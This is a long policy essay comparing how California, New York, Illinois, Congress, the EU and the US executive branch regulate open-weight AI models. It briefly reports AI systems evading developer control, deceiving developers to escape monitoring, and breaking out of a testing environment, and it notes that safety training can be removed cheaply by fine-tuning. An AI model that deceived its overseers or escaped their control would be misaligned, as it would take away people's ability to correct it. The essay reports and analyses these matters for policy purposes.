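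The bill's wording was the same for open and closed models, but complying was harder for developers of open ones. The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards after release, while a developer that publishes weights has to account before release for anything others might do with them. The duty to keep harm traceable was also much harder to meet if anyone could remove identifying marks and run the model in private.

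Supporters thought the heavier burden was justified because the danger was greater. Alexander accepted that the bill would eventually stop companies from publishing some models. Once a model can help someone make a nuclear weapon, training it to refuse gives little protection if anyone can reverse that training. Alexander responded to the prospect of such models staying closed with "Sounds . . . good?" The restriction might also be temporary. A model that could once have brought down the electricity grid might become safe to publish if electricity companies had AI good enough to protect the grid.

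Opponents thought open-source developers had no way to comply with the duty. Wiener had written that open-source developers who found an extremely hazardous capability would have to install reasonable safeguards. Howard answered that developers can put safeguards into a system but not into a model. If so, requiring developers to show that a model was safe before release would block every open frontier model.

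That conclusion overstated the final bill, which required reasonable care rather than proof. A developer could still have published a model if careful testing had found no serious ability to cause mass harm. Filtering the training data would have made a model more likely to pass such tests for some dangers.

The objection is much stronger for models whose abilities are uncertain. The available tests were immature, no court had applied the standard to AI, and damages could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A company earns little directly from a model it gives away, so its lawyers might have advised against publishing a model that was in fact safe. The bill's harm to open source would have depended on how often this happened, and its benefit on how much each model added to what attackers could already do. Neither side had good evidence on either question.

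### Who took which side

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. By June its registered supporters included the AI safety group Redwood Research, the California council of the Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also backed it. The digital privacy groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy offered to support it if legislators amended it. Most registered opponents were business associations.

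Some open-source organisations were less hostile to the bill than the investors who spoke up for them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener in August that they supported responsible AI development but that the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming their community. Y Combinator, which invests in young startups, had taken a harder line in June, warning in a letter that the bill could undermine competition, as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported. More than 140 companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener accused Y Combinator and the investment firm a16z of misleading startup founders.

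The investors' arguments matched their interests. Andreessen Horowitz managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, and startups save a great deal of money by building on free models. The veto letter listed 228 signatures, though at least four people appear twice. Many signatories were startup founders, and others were partners at Andreessen Horowitz or staff at Meta, NVIDIA and IBM. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. One signatory alleged in turn, without naming anyone, that some of the bill's supporters had set up companies to profit from it.

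Among the large developers, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta's position fitted its strategy of giving models away. OpenAI and Google mainly sold access to closed models, so they should have welcomed the bill if its main effect was to protect those models from competition from open ones. But the bill would also have exposed them to audits and lawsuits, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules instead. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, asked for changes. Wiener accepted several of them in August and told GovTech that they built on earlier changes for the open-source community. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, supported it.

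The dispute also divided Democrats. Wiener and most of the legislators who voted for the bill were Democrats, but Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto it. The signers who sat on the House Science Committee also wrote to the Assembly's speaker, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge".

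## How was the California dispute settled?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. It left out SB 1047's duties to take reasonable care over copies altered by other people and to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the two duties that open-source developers had most feared. New York and Illinois then took up the same approach, and members of Congress proposed to replace the state laws with a federal one.

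### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computing used to train them, regardless of their actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He still agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

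The message never mentions open-source developers or published weights. Its point about small models even weakens their case, since the obvious remedy would be to regulate more developers, including small teams that build on free models. The point about high-risk settings is closer to what Ng and Howard had wanted. A law based on how people use AI would put the duties on a hospital or a bank, for example, rather than on the publisher of the weights.

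But such a law would have the same weakness as Howard's proposal. Criminals would ignore it, and it would not apply to a misaligned model still inside the company training it. As Newsom said, the bill covered large models even when people used them for trivial tasks. It did so because the same model that drafts one person's emails may also help another plan an attack.

Mowshowitz replied that the safeguards Newsom described mostly consisted of having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

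### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to propose guardrails for future legislation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and had an AI startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million. The California Legislature nevertheless used the group's work to justify a new law. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it endorsed the group's principles and emphasised transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

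Late amendments narrowed the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the amendments required a safety plan only from large developers and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will hear from the open-source community and others and recommend changes each year from 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

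| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to stop training and every copy they controlled | No such duty |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; damages, and fines of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for later violations | No duty of care over the model; fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break the rules on publishing, reporting or honesty, or their own safety plan |
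| Audits | An independent audit every year | None, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Customer identification | Operators of computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Publication | A redacted safety protocol and audit report | A safety plan and summaries of risk assessments from large developers; a basic report on each new model from all frontier developers |
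| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Revenue threshold | None; the computing for a model had to cost more than $100 million | More than $500 million a year for the main duties |
| CalCompute | A 14-member group to plan a public cluster, if funded | The same, with a report due by 1 January 2027 |

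SB 53 still selects models by size, despite Newsom's main objection. It keeps the same cutoff of 10^26 operations but replaces the criterion of the model's cost with the company's revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. The change in how much the law required of developers probably mattered more to the outcome than the choice of threshold.

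Under SB 53, a company that trains a model above the cutoff but earns less than $500 million a year must still report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, those above that revenue line, so a well-funded startup with few customers could break these rules without being liable for a fine under SB 53.

### What the law means for published weights

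SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights, so a developer must publish the same report for an open model as for a closed one. Only the cybersecurity section of the safety plan treats them differently. It covers only unreleased weights, because anyone can download the released ones.

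SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in how it treats what happens after a model's release. It requires a large developer to explain how it deals with catastrophic risks, and an honest explanation for an open model would have to discuss fine-tuning. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. If a company's tests showed that cheap fine-tuning would let its model help with a biological weapon, the company could publish both the test results and the weights without breaking SB 53, unless its own safety plan ruled that out.

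People who adapt a published model are also better off. The law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer has used or intends to use, so a group that spends $2 million on fine-tuning would almost certainly have no duties. If an attacker then used the group's version to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid, nothing in SB 53 would make the original company pay for it. The damage would also fall short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at $1 billion in damage, or at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 does not change.

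Open-source developers thus won the argument that they should not be held responsible for what strangers do with their models, although the veto message had not mentioned it. In return they accepted a duty to disclose, which is a small burden for a company that already gives its model away.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. New York's governor has an unusual ability to seek changes to a bill that has already passed (MultiState, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul used it, and signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban on releasing such models and reduce the fines.

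The resulting New York law closely resembles SB 53 but is stricter in places. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same reporting deadline and maximum fine, and it also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement that California had given up. The legislature passed it in spring 2026, and it was still awaiting the governor's signature in June. By July, Charlie Bullock (2026) was counting it among existing state laws in *Congress Should Do Something*, though it had not yet taken effect.

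Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, doubts that the Illinois audits will achieve much. Each company pays its own auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. The act requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to define those standards or license auditors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the states up to June 2026, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that matched existing industry practice becoming law.

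### What the three worries gained and lost

Of the three concerns, misalignment gained the most in the law's wording. SB 53's findings name loss of control as a danger, which SB 1047's did not. The law counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophe, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also explain how they would deal with a model that gets around human oversight, but the law doesn't require them to be able to shut it down.

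The reporting rules are also narrower than they look. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under either rule, since nobody was hurt and the known facts concern hacking more than deception.

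Those who worried about misuse lost more. SB 53 left out SB 1047's customer checks and its duty to protect a model to a reasonable standard before training began. It still covers expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Unlike SB 1047, it counts cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", which excludes attacks that a human hacker directs closely.

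The results on concentration of power are mixed. The revenue threshold spares small companies most of the paperwork, and developers remain free to publish model weights because the law sets no release standard. But SB 53 does not regulate prices or competition, CalCompute remains a plan that depends on state funding, and the law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, though officials may pass them to legislators and the state must publish anonymous totals. The new whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. An employee who discovered a plan to use AI to seize power might have to rely on California's older law, which protects people who report illegal conduct.

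SB 53 also does little about race dynamics. A company may weaken its safety plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Publicity might deter some companies, but not if their rivals are all weakening their plans too.

### The federal bargain

SB 53 let California accept compliance with federal incident rules in place of its own if the federal rules were at least as strict. Many in Congress and the White House wanted *pre-emption*, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that December, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulated trade between states.

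On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a compromise, the 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, place the largest developers under federal rules much like California's. Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over pre-emption, according to Roll Call (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

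The audits were the main addition. Each large developer would have had to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the act becoming law, and every six months after that. The auditor would have had access to unredacted documents and checked whether the company was following the rules and whether its precautions against catastrophe were adequate. The center could have ordered extra audits, for example after an incident. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation.

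Bullock thought this was the best federal framework yet proposed. State laws let a company comply by publishing almost nothing of substance, and he cites the cursory safety plan of Elon Musk's company xAI as an example. Under the framework, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for safety plans and written rules against conflicts of interest among auditors. Passing a law would also have started building the expertise the federal government would need if AI became much more dangerous. Bullock argued that without a law, the executive branch would improvise, as it did that June when it used export controls against an Anthropic model. That argument should also appeal to people who fear concentrated power, because a statute can limit officials as well as companies.

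He nevertheless judged the draft harmful on balance because its pre-emption clause would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Some commentators read this as covering only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Bullock would have accepted the draft on those terms. But he expected courts to give more weight to a law's effect than to its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court set aside a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots might be overridden if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might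 override several states' laws on children's chatbots.

His more important objection concerned laws that did not exist yet. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the freeze would have stopped them from passing stronger ones between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater. The time limit weakens this objection, but California went from a veto to a signed law in a single year, so three years is still a long time to prevent states from responding. The audits were also weaker than they appeared, because the draft did not clearly require companies to fix the faults auditors found.

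The sponsors changed the bill considerably before introducing a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented it as a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act pre-empts state law on the same subjects that it regulates itself. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, notes that they would keep their powers over consumer protection and the safety of minors. This answers much of Bullock's complaint about breadth, but not the worry about future state laws on catastrophic risk, which the bill would still block.

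The new version is also stronger on misalignment. The June draft left out deception by a model, but the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes it. That text also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, supported the bill by citing an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

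The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

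## Why does the EU's AI Act spare open models some duties, and where does it stop?

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of most open models from some paperwork because lawmakers expected free models to help research and competition, and publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information the paperwork would contain. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Their developers must test them and reduce their dangers even if they publish the weights.

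The Act became law in 2024, and its rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The exemption for open models mainly addresses concerns about concentration of power, which in Europe usually means dependence on a few American companies. The exemption is limited because of concerns about misuse and, more explicitly than in SB 1047, misalignment.

### Systems and models

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is a component that can perform many kinds of tasks and that other firms can build into their own systems.

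Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes this exemption as surprisingly limited. It does not cover systems that have a banned or high-risk use or that interact directly with people. A company that gives away a program for sorting job applications therefore has to follow the same rules as a company that sells one.

The exemption for models matters more to the developers in this dispute. *Article 53* of the AI Act gives four basic duties to every *provider*, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and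 if the provider publishes the weights along with details of the model's architecture and use. Article 54(6) also exempts such providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
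| EU representative, if the provider is based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give the reasons. *Recital 102*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that free software and models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. It also treats a model as highly transparent if its weights and the accompanying information are public. But weights do not reveal what data the model was trained on, so the European Commission's *Recital 104* keeps the duties on copyright and training data.

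The exemption is a modest concession, because developers that publish a model usually write some documentation anyway, and the remaining duties can be awkward for those that trained on copyrighted books. Small firms that build on a poorly documented open model lose out, since they cannot require the developer to explain how the model behaves.

### Systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it is just as capable or has enough users. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category.

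According to Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse a model from the rules if it poses a systemic risk. That is sensible, because publishing the weights lets experts look for dangers but does not oblige anyone to. Recital 110 adds that the risk depends partly on how a developer releases a model and whether people can remove its guardrails. An open model may therefore need more care than a closed one with the same abilities.

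A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce its systemic risks; monitor and report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering.

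Some capable models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses at each step) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's base model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and puts R1 at roughly a third of the threshold. R1's licence also allows almost any use. Unless the Commission designates the model, DeepSeek's only duties are a copyright policy, a data summary and cooperation. The first two are not due until August 2027, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 two extra years.

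### Withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This would work for a closed model, because the company can switch off access, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Recital 112 of the AI Act explains that notifying the Commission early is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because enforcing the rules may be harder after release. The Commission therefore has its best chance to act between the notification and the release. But the Act does not require developers to get its approval before a release, so officials would have to find a danger within weeks and be confident enough to intervene.

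### The bargain of late 2023

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament proposed duties for all "foundation models", the usual term for them at the time. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. They wanted the law itself to regulate how people used AI, while developers would follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

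Germany had Aleph Alpha to protect, its main developer of language models, and France had Mistral, which was founded in Paris that spring and had quickly become Europe's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that lawmakers should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, lobbied for the same position.

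Ng and Howard later made much the same argument against SB 1047, but the European version was also about dependence on American firms. If only those firms could afford to comply, Europeans would have to rent an important technology from them, on terms set in California. The three governments were mostly concerned with industrial policy, and misalignment was hardly part of their case. Supporters of binding rules replied that firms building on a model could not fix dangers its developer had left in it.

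Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. It placed light duties on all providers, exempted open models from some of them, and reserved heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably crossed that threshold, but no Mistral model had. Mistral had argued against any binding rules for models and lost, but it escaped the heavier duties for the time being. A few days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent.

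On 26 February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership. According to *Timeline of Mistral AI*, the deal gave Mistral use of Microsoft's cloud infrastructure and gave Microsoft's customers access to Mistral's models. Microsoft also invested €15 million. At the same time, Mistral launched its new flagship model, Mistral Large, and kept the weights private. Some members of the European Parliament felt deceived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions had been a front for lobbying by big American companies.

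Mistral's deal with Microsoft damaged its credibility more than its argument. Microsoft's investment equaled less than 1% of Mistral's value of more than $2 billion, and selling through an American cloud did not give an American firm control of the company. Heavy duties on models might still have hurt European developers more than American ones. But the deal showed that sparing a European company from regulation would not by itself make Europe independent or keep that company's best models open.

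### Licences, money and modified models

The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how it interprets these rules. They are not binding, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act, so developers have good reason to follow them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

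Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. As Interoperable Europe explains, a licence may require users to credit the original developer and share the model on similar terms. The guidelines reject licences that allow only research, forbid commercial use, require a separate licence for certain commercial uses or set limits based on the number of users. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

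Charging money can also end the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* lists dual licensing as one example, where a model is free for some users but businesses must pay. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the provider needs the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer may still sell optional support for a free model. The exemption favours developers that let anyone use their work, including competitors. This fits the aim of limiting concentrated power, but it makes it harder to fund a strong open model.

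Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original compute is unknown, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for others. The new provider has to document only the changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models.

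Few people who fine-tune models will reach these limits, and removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing to reach them. Someone who does this to a systemic-risk model and shares the result has no duties as its provider, though other laws still apply to any crime they commit or help with. The rule benefits small open-source teams, but it also usually exempts the people who make the most dangerous change to a model from this part of the Act, which leaves the original developer to guard against that change in advance.

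### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet its duties. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and names four risks that every signatory must examine. Three mainly concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. The fourth is loss of control, which covers misalignment. The European Commission also includes loss of control over a model among the systemic risks the guidelines address. Misalignment therefore has a firmer place in European rules than it had in the public case for SB 1047. The four risks do not include a company or government using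 AI to gain unchecked power.

Signatories to the Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must justify their criteria and may not release a model that fails them. Their safeguards have to withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, and the Code takes account of how the developer releases the model. This raises the central problem of SB 1047 again, because a developer that finds a seriously dangerous ability would have to remove the ability itself or keep the weights private. However, the Code's security measures against theft no longer apply once a developer has published the weights.

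OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that didn't sign are still subject to the Act, but some of the most important publishers of open models made no public commitment to the Code's methods.

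### One model below the threshold and one probably above it

Mistral's models are an example of how the rules work. heise online's *Mistral 3* describes a family of models that Mistral published under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, changes and redistribution. By the rule of thumb above, the one with 14 billion parameters would pass the 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model after about 1.2 trillion tokens, which is not much for a modern model. It would need about 119 trillion to reach 10^25, an implausible amount for a model that small.

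Mistral therefore needs only a copyright policy and a data summary for this model, and must cooperate with the authorities. A developer in California or Shenzhen could publish the same model without appointing an EU representative. If training the model took 10^24 operations, a team that fine-tuned it would become a provider only after using more than about 3.3 × 10^23 operations of its own. That team would get the same exemption if it published the result under the same licence.

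Mistral Large 4 is a harder case. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the training took roughly two months. Each chip can perform up to about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a common number format. The chips would have performed 4.9 × 10^25 operations if they had run at that speed for 60 days. Real training runs often achieve 30 to 40% of the maximum, which would give between 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. Anything above about 20% would take the model past the threshold.

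Large 4 is probably a systemic-risk model, but its size leaves some doubt. With 49 billion active parameters, it would have needed 34 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^25 operations. Other developers have used that much, but many have used less, and Mistral has apparently not published a total.

Large 4 would probably lose the exemption in any case because of its licence. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that any company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Mistral for every commercial use of Large 4. That looks like the kind of commercial restriction that the guidelines don't allow for exempt models. Mistral would then have to provide the full documentation regardless of the model's training compute, and the threshold would affect only whether it also had to meet the safety duties.

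Large 4 also shows how little time the Commission can have to act before a model's weights are published. Mistral offered a preview through its own service from 6 October 2026, while cybersecurity firms and state authorities tested the model. It published the weights on 29 October. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) notes that Mistral had seen some misuse for cyberattacks in live traffic and was adjusting the model's guardrails. According to Mistral, the released version refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but Maier points out that this figure does not measure how the model behaves after someone removes its safety training by fine-tuning.

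Large 4 also bears on the argument of 2023, since the Act has not stopped a European company from training and publishing a very large model. Mistral now emphasises that customers can run the model under their own control, which is a real form of independence. But the chips are American, and Microsoft also sells access to the model on its cloud platform.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office does this work, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

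The break-in at Hugging Face had just shown that the Office might know little about such incidents. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

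The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) approved on 29 June, left Article 53 and its open-source exemption unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including open ones, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit content about people without their consent. The ban also covers systems released under an open licence, because Article 2(12) does not exempt banned systems.

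The same rules apply to Chinese developers as to any others. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the rules cover providers in any country who place a model on the EU market, even free of charge. Some Chinese licences would also fail the Commission's test of openness. For example, KIberblick reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement if they sell access to the model.

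Those rules may be hard to enforce against Chinese companies. A Chinese company that publishes a fully open model below the threshold needs no representative in the EU, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact. If the model is above the threshold, the company must appoint a representative, but a fine would be hard to collect from a company that ignores the Act and has no European business. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer received the August requests. The Commission has more influence over Mistral, which has its headquarters, data centres and many customers in the EU, than over the Chinese companies whose open models currently outperform Mistral's.

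## Why did the US government decline to restrict open weights from 2023 to 2025?

The Biden administration declined to restrict open weights because it found too little evidence that publishing models added much danger. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open models and preparing to act if they became dangerous. Its export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration wanted other countries to build on American open models instead of Chinese ones, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered open models federal support.

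### The 2023 order and the consultation

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on powerful models with widely available weights. Biden expected such models to bring substantial benefits for innovation but also substantial security risks, for example because users could remove the safeguards.

The inquiry covered *dual-use foundation models*. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Misalignment was therefore formally part of the inquiry from the start.

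The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, conducted the review. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its findings that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their *marginal risk*, the extra harm they make possible beyond closed models and existing tools. Suppose officials are deciding whether to let a company publish a model that writes convincing phishing emails. They compare it with closed models, since a criminal may be able to trick one into doing the same job. They also compare it with search engines, ordinary hacking tools and smaller AI models, and with open models that people have already downloaded, which a ban can't take back. Only harm that none of these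 already makes possible counts against publication. NTIA measured benefits the same way.

This method keeps a government from banning an open model for something a search engine does just as well. It also makes officials consider what a ban would change. Most people who commented on the method agreed with it.

Its weak point is the comparison with earlier open models, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open model increases the number of people who could carry out an attack by 10%, and officials intervene only when a single release adds at least 20%. They would never intervene, yet after ten releases about 2.6 times as many people could carry out the attack (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6). Foreign developers can raise the baseline too. The comparison with closed models has a similar flaw, since the difference may stay small while open and closed models both become more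 dangerous. NTIA recognised part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

Officials could instead measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. That would show the accumulated danger but exaggerate the benefit of stopping any one release. In the example, banning the tenth release would prevent only the last 10% increase. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible test for a single model but a poor one for deciding whether a series of releases needs a policy, because such a policy has to start early to do much good.

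### What NTIA found

NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet already did. An attacker would also need materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. NTIA thought later models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or specialised data.

It was unclear how much open weights added to the danger of cyberattacks. NTIA expected them to help attackers most in the short term with phishing and similar deception, while defenders could also use open models to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI had caught hackers linked to foreign governments using ChatGPT. NTIA took this to suggest that such hackers might use closed models even when open ones were available, though OpenAI could at least cut off their access.

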